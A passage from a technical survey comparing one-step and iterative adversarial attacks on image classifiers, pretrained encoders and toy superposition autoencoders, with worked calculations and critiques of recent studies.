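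This explanation is complete for feature distance but only partial for a classifier's loss. McNeal and Ratan Murty's calculation shows that the gradient of a single output is the best first-order direction for that output, and that v₁ is generally worse. The same is true for a loss. So if a one-step attack on a classifier does worse than an iterative one, the loss or the network must curve within the budget. With many classes, curvature in the loss alone can cause this gap, because u changes as the class probabilities change.

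### Does the largest movement do the most harm?

An attacker can move the features as far as possible in the hope that later computation will go wrong. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested this on hidden layers of image classifiers. They wanted a single perturbation that would work on most images, so they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one matrix and used a version of the power method to find the input direction that the matrix stretches most. Storing this matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would have taken about 30 terabytes, but the power method only needs its products with vectors.

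The attack used no labels, ran for many rounds, and changed each pixel value by at most 10/255 (an l∞ limit). Its best perturbations changed the predicted class of 52% of 50,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50.

However, a larger singular value did not reliably mean more harm. On VGG-19, the most effective perturbation came from a layer with a singular value of 785, while the perturbation from a layer with a singular value of 3,064 changed only 52% of predictions. Part of this mismatch is expected because singular values at different layers are in different units, but an attacker still cannot pick the best layer by comparing them.

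*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) extended the method to vision transformers, a newer type of image encoder, and allowed large changes to only 5% of the pixels. The sparse perturbation changed 52.5% of predictions on a standard vision transformer, against 26% for the original method. These attacks were also iterative. The two percentages were not measured at equal budgets, because the sparse attack could change a chosen pixel value by its full range.

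### Recent attacks on pretrained encoders

Most recent attacks on pretrained encoders use l∞ limits and many steps, so there is little direct evidence about one-step l2 attacks. In one experiment, McNeal and Ratan Murty used a single gradient step with an l2 budget of 5 to attack the average predicted response of 50 voxels, which are small volumes of brain tissue in a scan. The step strongly changed the predictions of the encoder it was computed on but had little effect on other ordinarily trained encoders, even though all the encoders predicted brain activity about equally well.

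To check that this was not a quirk of using one output, they computed the singular vectors of the Jacobian for all 50 voxels. The dominant singular vectors of different encoders were nearly perpendicular. Adversarially trained encoders had more directions in common. An attacker who has to guess which encoder a system uses should therefore not expect one gradient from a different encoder to work. (For their measurements of overall sensitivity, McNeal and Ratan Murty took five steps instead of one.)

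Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one-step and iterative l2 attacks on 42 pretrained encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINO, in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its output for 100 ImageNet classes, and tested it on 994 images. The attack objective was the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the class that came second on the clean image. The budget was ε = 0.25, a root-mean-square change of only 0.16/255 on a 224×224 image.

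For each image, they compared three quantities with the drop in margin that the linear approximation predicts, ε‖g‖:

- the clean margin, λ
- the shortfall, κ, by which one step misses the predicted drop
- the drift, ρ, which is the further drop that an iterative attack achieves beyond the one-step attack.

All three are in units of the predicted drop, so the margin left after the iterative attack is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, and the image survives if this is positive. Suppose the clean margin λ is 1.5, one step achieves 70% of the predicted drop (κ = 0.3), and PGD adds another 0.6 (ρ = 0.6). The remaining margin is then 1.5 + 0.3 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a longer search raises the drift ρ to 0.9, the margin falls to −0.1 and the attack succeeds.

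The drift varied widely between encoders. In five encoders that Huang and colleagues studied more closely, the median drift under a 50-step attack ranged from 0.19 to 1.87. For the encoder at 1.87, the iterative attack typically gained more than the single step did, by nearly twice the whole predicted one-step drop. Across 600 saved perturbations, drift closely tracked how much of the gain came from moving at right angles to the first gradient, so the single step fell short mainly because its direction was wrong.

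Drift also helped identify encoders that only looked robust. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept the correct class ahead on 60.1% of images under 10 steps but on only 8.4% under 200 steps, while a DINO encoder's share fell by only 2 percentage points. Across the 42 encoders, median drift at 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the drop from 10 to 200 steps, whereas the share of images surviving 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with it. The gap between one step and ten can therefore be more informative than either attack alone. These figures all measure a classifier's margin, and the shortfall for feature distance could be different.

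Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, studied the target-vector objective on six encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. They changed each image to move its vector toward the vector of a sentence naming another class and away from the true class. They ran 20 steps under l∞ limits of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, so the results do not show what one l2 step would do.

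The altered images were scored by a ResNet-50 classifier outside the attack to test whether it would also detect the target. The reference level was 5.37, based on images blended half and half with a real picture of the target class. At a limit of 4/255, every encoder's perturbations scored between 0.08 and 0.39. Even at 64/255, a very visible change, the highest score was 5.24. Perturbations computed on adversarially fine-tuned encoders scored higher at the two larger limits than those computed on ordinary CLIP.

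In a separate comparison, a stronger attack using 100 steps of PGD raised similarity to the target vector to as much as 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the 20-step method, but had no more effect on the judge. For ordinary CLIP, the distance an image's vector moved towards the target had essentially no correlation with the increase in the judge's evidence for the target. A large movement in feature space shows that the attacked encoder is vulnerable, but it does not show that the image now contains features of the target that another network would detect.

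### Text encoders

To prepare a sentence for a text encoder, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table of learned vectors called embeddings. Backpropagation can compute gradients for the embeddings but not for the choice of token, because tokens are discrete. An attacker therefore cannot make arbitrarily small changes to the text itself.

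A one-step l2 attack on a text encoder therefore joins the sentence's token embeddings into one vector, computes the gradient g of the objective with respect to that vector, and adds ε·g/‖g‖ to it. For ten tokens with 512 numbers each, the vector has 5,120 coordinates. If the objective is distance from the clean output, the attack needs a random start here too.

The perturbed embeddings need not match anything a person could type. A table with 50,000 tokens contains 50,000 isolated points in a 512-dimensional space, and the perturbed vectors almost always fall between them. Replacing each perturbed embedding with the nearest one in the table may undo the attack, and certainly will if every embedding has moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Only someone who runs the model themselves and can insert vectors after the lookup can use the perturbation directly.

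The budget is also harder to interpret for embeddings than for images. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights applied to them leaves the encoder's output unchanged, but makes the same ε half as large relative to the embeddings. An embedding budget therefore means little without the typical length of an embedding or the typical distance between neighbours for comparison.

The gradient can still help find a typed attack. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the objective by about g·(e′ − e), so one backward pass gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The estimate is often poor because embeddings are usually far apart, so the attacker has to run the encoder on the most promising sentences to see which work.

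Other attacks on text do not use the gradient. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made CLIP's text encoder more robust by training it on sentences with one altered character. Their objective was the squared distance from the clean sentence's vector. To find a harmful edit, they put a space at 50 random positions in turn, kept the position where it moved the vector furthest, and then tried 50 random characters there. The zero gradient at the clean sentence does not matter because the attack only compares the encoder's outputs.

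This training raised CLIP's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random edits gave about half that improvement. The study used iterative l∞ attacks with a limit of 2/255 on the image encoders, so neither half of it tests a one-step l2 attack. But a person could type every altered sentence in the study, while a gradient step on embeddings rarely corresponds to text that anyone could type.

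## Experiments on small encoders with known features

The features of a pretrained image encoder aren't known in advance, so when a one-step attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the encoder is robust or the attack is poor. Toy encoders remove some of this uncertainty. The researcher chooses the features, trains a network with about 2,000 weights to compress them, and can work out from the weights which perturbations should do the most harm.

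### Superposition and interference

Most of this work uses an autoencoder that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder is a matrix W that maps the n features to m hidden units, with m smaller than n. The decoder uses the same matrix transposed, adds a bias b to each output and applies a ReLU:

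$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x̂ and x small.

Column W_i of W is the direction in hidden space that represents feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product W_i·W_j, which is the change in output i, before the ReLU, when feature j rises by 1. The encoder can store up to m features in perpendicular directions, so that each feature affects only its own output. If it stores more than m, some directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. The spurious change that one feature then causes in another's output is called interference.

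Elhage and colleagues found that whether a network stores features that interfere in this way depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is always active, the network stores about m of them and ignores the rest. When features are rarely active, two that overlap seldom occur together, so the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the interference. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. One common arrangement is the antipodal pair, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions.

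Each stored feature has a column of W with length about 1, so the sum of the squared entries of W is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by m gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

These protections work as long as few features are active at once. An attacker can instead change many overlapping features slightly, choosing each change to raise the same output.

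### An attack computed from the weights

Before its ReLU, output i is a linear function of the input, and its gradient is row i of WᵀW. The usual derivation then gives the best perturbation for raising that output:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{(W^\top W)_i}{\|(W^\top W)_i\|_2}.$$

Elhage and colleagues computed one such perturbation for each feature and kept the most harmful one, with ε set to a tenth of the average input norm. This analytic attack consists of n one-step l2 attacks, each with a single output as its objective. Because it ignores the ReLU, its candidate directions are the same for every input.

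They had first tried to find perturbations by gradient descent, but this worked badly on very sparse data because 99% of the time the output units were in the ReLU's zero range, where the gradient is zero.

The perturbation raises output i by ε‖(WᵀW)_i‖, so the damage depends on the length of row i of WᵀW. Without superposition, the row contains a single 1, so a clean output of zero rises to ε and the squared error is ε². In an antipodal pair, the row is (1, −1), its length is √2, and the squared error is 2ε². More generally, if the stored directions have length 1 and spread evenly over the hidden space, the squared length of each row equals the number of features per dimension. Four features per dimension would therefore make the attack's squared error four times as large as it is without superposition, ignoring the bias.

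Elhage and colleagues report that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude much about real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

### Two features in one hidden unit

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one hidden unit. Let the encoder weights be (1, −1), an antipodal pair, with zero bias, and let the input be (0.8, 0). The hidden unit equals 0.8, the outputs before the ReLU are (0.8, −0.8), and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0), which matches the input exactly.

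Suppose the attacker maximises the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original input (0.8, 0), which stays fixed while the perturbed input changes. As with feature distance, the gradient at the clean input is zero, so the attack needs a random start.

If this start adds (0.003, 0.001), the hidden unit becomes 0.802 and the reconstruction (0.802, 0), which is off by 0.002 in the first coordinate. The gradient is

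$$2 \times 0.002 \times (1, -1) = (0.004, -0.004),$$

and dividing it by its length gives (1, −1)/√2. With ε = 0.08, a tenth of the input's length, a step in this direction from the clean input changes the reconstruction to (0.913, 0). The squared error is 0.0128, or 2ε², the largest that any perturbation of this length can cause. Spending the whole budget on the first feature would cause only half as much.

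Almost any noise produces a step along the same line. If the noise raises the second feature more than the first, the step points along (−1, 1)/√2 instead of (1, −1)/√2, which is equally harmful. The two directions differ in harm if features have to stay between 0 and 1, because a step along (1, −1)/√2 would make the second feature negative, and clipping would undo that part of the change.

The worst direction also depends on keeping the target fixed at the original input. If the attacker instead compares the reconstruction with the perturbed input, the squared error is twice the square of the change to the second feature, and the worst direction becomes (0, 1) or (0, −1). An autoencoder that reproduces the perturbed input exactly would have zero squared error under this comparison, but ε² with the target fixed.

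Noise solves the problem of a perfect reconstruction, but it may not solve the problem of closed ReLUs. If both outputs of the same encoder have a bias of −0.1 and the input is (0, 0), both outputs stay at zero until the two input values differ by more than 0.1. After noise of length 0.01 the gradient is still exactly zero, so neither one gradient step nor 50 will move the input. Yet a perturbation of length 0.2 along (1, −1)/√2 raises the first output to 0.18. The attacker can find it with much larger noise or with the analytic attack.

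### One gradient step on 100 features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) mainly attacked toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden units by adding noise and then taking one l2 gradient step. They preferred this to the analytic attack, which raises a single output as far as possible, because doing so may not cause the most damage to the reconstruction as a whole.

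The experiments used a budget ε of 10% of the average input length. With 100 features, this is about ‖x‖/√d, the scale at which one step fools random networks. At the sparsest setting, about ten features are active and the average input length is about 1.8, so ε is 0.18. A perturbation that short cannot erase a typical active feature, whose value is 0.5. But in an encoder with four features per dimension, it can raise one output by 0.36 before the bias takes effect, which can look much like the presence of a feature that is absent from the input.

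Closed ReLUs are less of a problem in this range than in the sparser data on which gradient descent failed. With each feature active 10% of the time, only about one input in 40,000 has no active features. But most outputs are still closed on any given input, so the gradient contains no information about them.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. To change superposition, they trained models at 30 sparsity levels, with the share of active features falling from 100% to 10%. Models trained on sparser features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to the attack, relative to the model trained on the densest data. In a repeat of the original experiment with the analytic attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99.

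The trend had one exception, a marked dip in vulnerability where the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain it. The two-feature example suggests a possible reason. A push along the pair's shared line raises one output and lowers the other, and if the lowered feature was absent, the ReLU discards half of the effect.

Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the models hard to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and let less of the gradient through. The budget also shrinks, from about 0.58 on the densest data to 0.18 on the sparsest. But the model trained on the densest data is a poor baseline because it has room for only about 20 of the 100 features. It reconstructs badly even without an attack, so comparing relative errors would make it look robust.

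The opposite test avoids some of these difficulties because it compares models trained on the same data. Gorton and Lewis trained new models at each sparsity, giving equal weight to clean inputs and inputs perturbed by the attack, with a budget of 10% of each input's length. These models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined most closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the model trained on perturbed inputs as in the ordinary one.

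The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their total. The experiments support a causal link in this autoencoder, but the number of stored features doesn't fully determine how vulnerable it is.

### Counting active features in ResNet18

Nobody can read the features of a trained image network from its weights, so Gorton and Lewis estimated them for ResNet18, a small image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of many learned directions. They counted how many of these directions were active on 100,000 images before and after attacks with the sign attack (FGSM) and PGD.

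| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the early layers, a one-step attack activates about as many extra features as PGD, or more. By the last stage its effect has almost disappeared, while PGD nearly triples the count. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer.

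The table suggests that one step can fall far short in a deep encoder, but it doesn't measure by how much. It counts active directions instead of damage to the features or lost accuracy, and Gorton and Lewis do not state the budget of either attack. A step in the sign of the gradient is also not an l2 step. They also give the widths of the network's four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, but ResNet18's last stage has 512.

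In the same study, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent pattern with a different measure. They calculated each learned direction's share of the total activation and converted these shares into an effective number of features. Fifty equally active directions count as 50 features, and rarely used directions add little to the total.

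Adversarial training with PGD up to doubled this number in networks that distinguished two classes and reduced it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Robustness can therefore improve even as this measure of superposition increases.

Neither measurement shows the overlap between features directly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks, or whether they can be vulnerable without it.

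### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked what adversarial training does to individual features. As before, the autoencoder had 100 features and 20 hidden units, and the attack added noise and then took one l2 step. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column of W had a length below 0.01.

At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. Elimadi then made a second dataset to find out which features the adversarially trained models drop. It had 30 features labelled robust, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 labelled non-robust, with values multiplied by 0.2. The labels come from an earlier theory that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the class well but that small perturbations can disrupt.

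The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinarily trained models dropped none. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features.

The budget may explain this striking result. Elimadi set ε to 10% of the average input length in each training batch, and the large features determine almost all of that length. The following calculation is for a sparsity of 0.9.

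1. The code keeps only random values above 0.9, so an active feature has a value of about 0.95 before scaling. That becomes 5.7 for a robust feature and 0.19 for a non-robust one.
2. On average, 3 of the 30 robust features and 7 of the 70 non-robust features are active.
3. Three active robust features give an input of length 5.7 × √3 ≈ 9.9. Allowing for the varying number of active features lowers the average to about 9.4, and the non-robust features add almost nothing.
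4. The budget is therefore ε ≈ 0.1 × 9.4 ≈ 0.94.

A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the budget is almost five times its largest possible value. Erasing all seven active non-robust features takes a perturbation of length 0.19 × √7 ≈ 0.50, which is well within the budget. An active robust feature has a value of at least 5.4, about six times the budget.

Under these conditions, dropping the small features makes sense, whatever their labels. Ignoring all 70 adds about 7 × 0.19² ≈ 0.25 to the squared error of an average clean input. If the encoder stores them, an attacker can make an absent feature appear with a strength of 0.94, which alone adds 0.88 to the squared error.

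The same explanation applies to the other sparsity levels. At 0.78 the budget rises to about 1.35, while the small features still cannot exceed 0.2. The experiment therefore can't distinguish features that are non-robust from features that are merely smaller than the budget. Elimadi notes that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. Repeating the training with an ε well below 0.19 would test whether the same 70 features still disappear.

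This objection applies less to the first dataset, where all features had the same scale. At a sparsity of 0.9, the budget was about 0.3, while an active feature had a value of at least 0.9. The adversarially trained model still dropped more features than the ordinary one. This supports the general claim that training on one-step attacks makes the autoencoder store fewer features, but not the stronger claim about which features it drops.

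Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than retained ones. The paper defines its interference matrix as WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, but comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. For the encoder (1, −1), WWᵀ is the single number 2, while WᵀW has four entries, including the −1 that describes the interference between the two features.

This may only be a misprint, since Elimadi finds interference near −1 for many retained features, the value WᵀW gives for an antipodal pair. Another problem is that Elimadi rescaled W before computing interference. If this gave every column length 1, a dropped feature with a column shorter than 0.01 would count as much as a stored one, and its measured interference would describe a direction that the encoder hardly uses.

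### A classifier with an exact one-step optimum

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaced reconstruction with classification. Each input value counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network computes h = W_e x, with m hidden units, and gives class c the score w_c·h. If k is larger than m, the class directions w_c must overlap.

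An attacker who wants to turn class j into class k can raise the margin, the score of k minus the score of j:

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e x.$$

The margin is linear in x, so its gradient is the same at every input, W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). The best perturbation of length ε is then exactly

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)\|_2},$$

the one-step l2 attack on the margin, which further steps cannot improve.

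Interference determines which inputs the attack changes. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks with three classes and two hidden units. In both, classes 1 and 2 have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each class has one input value, which shares its direction. In the first network, class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2. An attack from class 1 to class 2 is then proportional to (−1, 1, 0), so it doesn't change the input for class 3. In the second, class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2. The same attack is then proportional to (−1, 1, −√2), so half of its squared length comes from changing the input for class 3, and the gain in margin rises from 1.41ε to 2ε.

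Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD with an l2 budget of 0.2 to test whether an iterative attack finds the closed-form optimal direction by itself. They measured the cosine similarity between each successful attack's perturbation and that optimum.

| Classes | Hidden units | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random directions scored 0.00. Since the margin is linear, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.92 raises it 92% as much as the optimal perturbation of the same length. Versions of the two larger networks with biases and ReLUs on the class scores gave the same cosines, 0.96 and 0.92.

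A random direction is an easy comparison to beat, because any perturbation that succeeds must point at least partly towards the other class. A replication in 2026 therefore also measured random directions that happened to succeed. Their cosines with the optimum were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for the three sizes of network. PGD's cosine was 1.00 for all three, so it aligned with the optimum much better than success alone requires. The replicators think their PGD cosines were higher than the original ones because they let PGD run to the end, whereas the original attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed.

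These cosines don't measure how well an ordinary one-step attack would do, because the closed form needs a target class and the comparison used the class that PGD had already reached. A one-step attack on the classification loss mixes the margin gradients for all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, so its direction may differ from the closed-form direction unless one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability. Running the closed-form attack once for each wrong class avoids this problem but requires computing k − 1 candidate perturbations.

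### Robust accuracy as superposition grows

Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition by changing the number of classes per hidden unit, k/m. The table shows robust accuracy (%) at ε = 0.2 for their experiments and the replication.

| Classes per hidden unit | Stevinson and colleagues, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Stevinson and colleagues, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
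| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy decreases down every column, so the replication supports the main result. The replicators trained the models for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made the networks with two hidden units more robust. With five hidden units, their accuracies were lower than the original ones wherever there was superposition. They attribute this to a stronger PGD attack with random starts, larger steps and five restarts, settings that the original paper describes but its released code lacks. Attack strength can therefore change measured robustness by more than ten points even in a network this small.

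With one class per hidden unit, the class directions can be perpendicular, and Stevinson and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. The robust accuracy of 92.0% in the same setting is therefore surprising. Mistakes on clean inputs may account for part of the 8-point gap, since they lower robust accuracy but don't count as successful attacks. However, the paper reports clean accuracy above 95%, so these mistakes would account for less than 5 points.

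Adding classes also makes the task harder because more wrong answers are within reach, so the fall in robust accuracy isn't purely an effect of overlap. In a more direct test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the closed-form formula doesn't establish what causes vulnerability. The formula also holds for perpendicular directions.

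The geometry also affects whether an attack computed on one network works on another. When the features were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features had strong, regular correlations, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The replication found the same trend. However, Stevinson and colleagues expect features that occur together to take perpendicular directions, and in the replication such features often collapsed onto a shared direction when hidden units were scarce.

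Outside the toy setting, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the class scores in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and used PGD to attack the whole network. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.16 with ten units, one for each class.

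Yet accuracy under an l∞ attack of 2/255 barely rose, from 11.5% with two units to 13.8% with ten. Overlap in the last layer shaped the perturbations, but removing most of that overlap did not make the classifier robust. The rest of the vulnerability probably came from the earlier layers, where the features are unknown.

### The missing comparison of one step with many

None of these studies compared the reconstruction errors from the one-step attack and an iterative attack on the same toy autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues switched from gradient descent to the analytic attack. Gorton and Lewis used the one-step and analytic attacks on their autoencoders and ran PGD only on ResNet18. Elimadi used only the one-step attack, and Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on a classifier for which one step is already optimal. Gorton and Lewis describe their perturbation as the worst case within the budget,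 but they assumed this without testing it.

A rough calculation shows how far a one-step attack falls short of the strongest attack. Suppose the clean reconstruction is perfect, no ReLU switches on or off during the attack, and the encoder's feature directions have length 1 and spread evenly over its hidden units. Adding noise and then taking one gradient step is then one round of the power method, restricted to the active outputs. If two outputs are active and their directions have a dot product of 0.5, one step typically causes about 93% of the largest possible squared error, and a second step raises this to 99%.

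More open outputs mean more directions to choose between. With ten random directions in 20 dimensions, which roughly matches Gorton and Lewis's sparsest models, one step would produce about 70% of the largest squared error. Trained directions aren't random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The calculation also leaves out outputs whose ReLUs are closed, which could widen the gap between one-step and iterative attacks. As an attack moves away from the clean input, some of these ReLUs open, and the next gradient includes interference that the earlier one missed. An iterative attack can exploit this interference as it appears, but a one-step attack can't because it has already chosen its direction. If all the ReLUs are closed near the starting point, both attacks fail, so a fair test on the toy autoencoder would have to vary the size of the noise as well as the number of steps.

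## One step against iterative attacks on trained networks

An iterative attack can beat a single gradient step when the gradient changes direction within the budget. Two input coordinates are enough to show this. Suppose the attack objective is

$$L = \delta_1 + 2\delta_2^2,$$

with the clean input at δ = (0, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), so the one-step attack moves to (ε, 0) and gains ε. The second coordinate has no slope at the clean input, but its contribution grows with the square of the distance and eventually overtakes the first.

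A perturbation of length ε at an angle θ to the gradient gains ε cos θ + 2ε² sin² θ. For ε up to 0.25, the gain is largest at θ = 0, so one step is exactly optimal. For larger ε, the maximum gain is 2ε² + 1/8, at cos θ = 1/(4ε).

| Budget ε | One-step gain | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.125 | 47% |
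| 2 | 2 | 8.125 | 25% |

At ε = 1 the best perturbation is (0.25, 0.97) or its mirror image (0.25, −0.97), about 76 degrees away from the gradient.

PGD does no better if it starts at the clean input. The gradient is (1, 4δ₂) and δ₂ starts at zero, so every step points along the first axis and δ₂ stays zero. A thousand steps gain 1.0, the same as one step. Comparing the gradients at the clean and perturbed inputs doesn't reveal the problem either, because both are (1, 0).

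A tiny random start fixes this. Starting from (0, 0.01) with ε = 1 and a step size of 0.25, PGD gains 1.08 after 5 steps, 1.70 after 10 and 2.11 after 20. The same start hardly helps a one-step attack, since its direction becomes (1, 0.04) and its gain rises only to 1.002. Such an exact symmetry is unlikely in a trained network, where the gradient usually changes direction as soon as the attack moves, so PGD often gains more than a one-step attack even when it starts from the clean input.

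### Better searches within a fixed budget

PGD cannot reach the edge of the ball if the number of steps times the step size is less than ε, whereas a one-step attack reaches it immediately. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found ten-step PGD weaker than the sign attack on tabular cybersecurity data with a step size of 0.01, and stronger only once the step size reached about 0.05. The paper attributes this to the projection cutting steps short. For the larger of its budgets, ε = 0.30, a simpler explanation is that PGD could not use the full budget, since ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.10.

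Auto-PGD, from 2020, removes this choice. *NERO-Net* (2026) describes how it follows the same gradient-and-projection scheme but shortens its steps automatically based on the search's progress. It first explores the ball with long steps, then refines the result with short ones. Some other versions of PGD add momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), this can steady the search and make the attack more effective.

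The choice of objective also matters, because an attack that only lowers the probability of the correct class can reach a high loss without changing the network's answer. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example of two perturbed versions of one image. The first had a cross-entropy loss of 1.196, but the network still classified it correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 30% and no wrong class more than 20%. The second had a lower loss, 1.057, but fooled the network, which gave the correct class 35% and one wrong class 57%. A one-step attack on cross-entropy has the same weakness.

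AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboards, combines four attacks to make up for the blind spots of each:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, using a ratio of differences between class scores as its objective
- FAB, which searches for the shortest harmful perturbation
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and therefore still works when the gradient is misleading.

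### Searching for the shortest perturbation

DeepFool, from 2016, treats the network as linear at the current point and estimates the distance to the nearest class boundary. Let m be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. The estimated distance to the boundary between them is m/‖∇m‖, so a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give a distance of 0.5. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class, moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats from the new point until the prediction changes.

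With two classes, DeepFool's first iteration is a one-step l2 attack on the margin, with the step length chosen automatically. Later iterations correct for curvature, but the attack stops once it crosses a boundary and doesn't search for a closer crossing.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from 2017, looks for the closest crossing by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + C\max(m, 0).$$

The first term shortens the perturbation, and the second pushes the margin down until the prediction changes. A change of variables keeps the pixel values in their legal range. The constant C is hard to choose because too small a value leaves the image correctly classified and too large a value makes the perturbation longer than necessary. Rony and colleagues found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images of handwritten digits, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore searches separately for each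 image, trying nine values of C, with up to 10,000 steps each.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the constant by controlling the length directly. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed image, scale it to the step size and add it to the perturbation.
2. Raise ε by 5% if the network still classifies the current image correctly, and lower it by 5% otherwise.
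3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixel values.

DDN starts from the clean image with ε = 1, so its first round produces exactly the one-step l2 attack with ε = 1.05. The later rounds improve the perturbation's direction and shorten it, while the step size falls from 1 to 0.01.

Like DeepFool, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary, 2020) uses a linear estimate of the boundary, but it moves along the boundary towards the point closest to the original image, which makes each step slower. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) measured about 84 milliseconds per query for FAB on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 24 for DDN.

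Pintor and colleagues' attack, FMN, combines ideas from both. Until it first fools the network, it sets the budget to the current perturbation's length plus the estimated distance to the boundary, m/‖∇m‖. After that, it raises or lowers the budget by a percentage, as DDN does, but shrinks the percentage over time so that the search settles near the boundary. FMN also follows the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, and shortens the perturbation only when it exceeds the budget. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full budget, which works for the l2 norm but not for sparse perturbations.

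### Putting both kinds of attack on one scale

A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest perturbation of each image that succeeds. The success rate at any ε is the share of images whose shortest perturbation has length at most ε, so one run gives the success rate for every budget.

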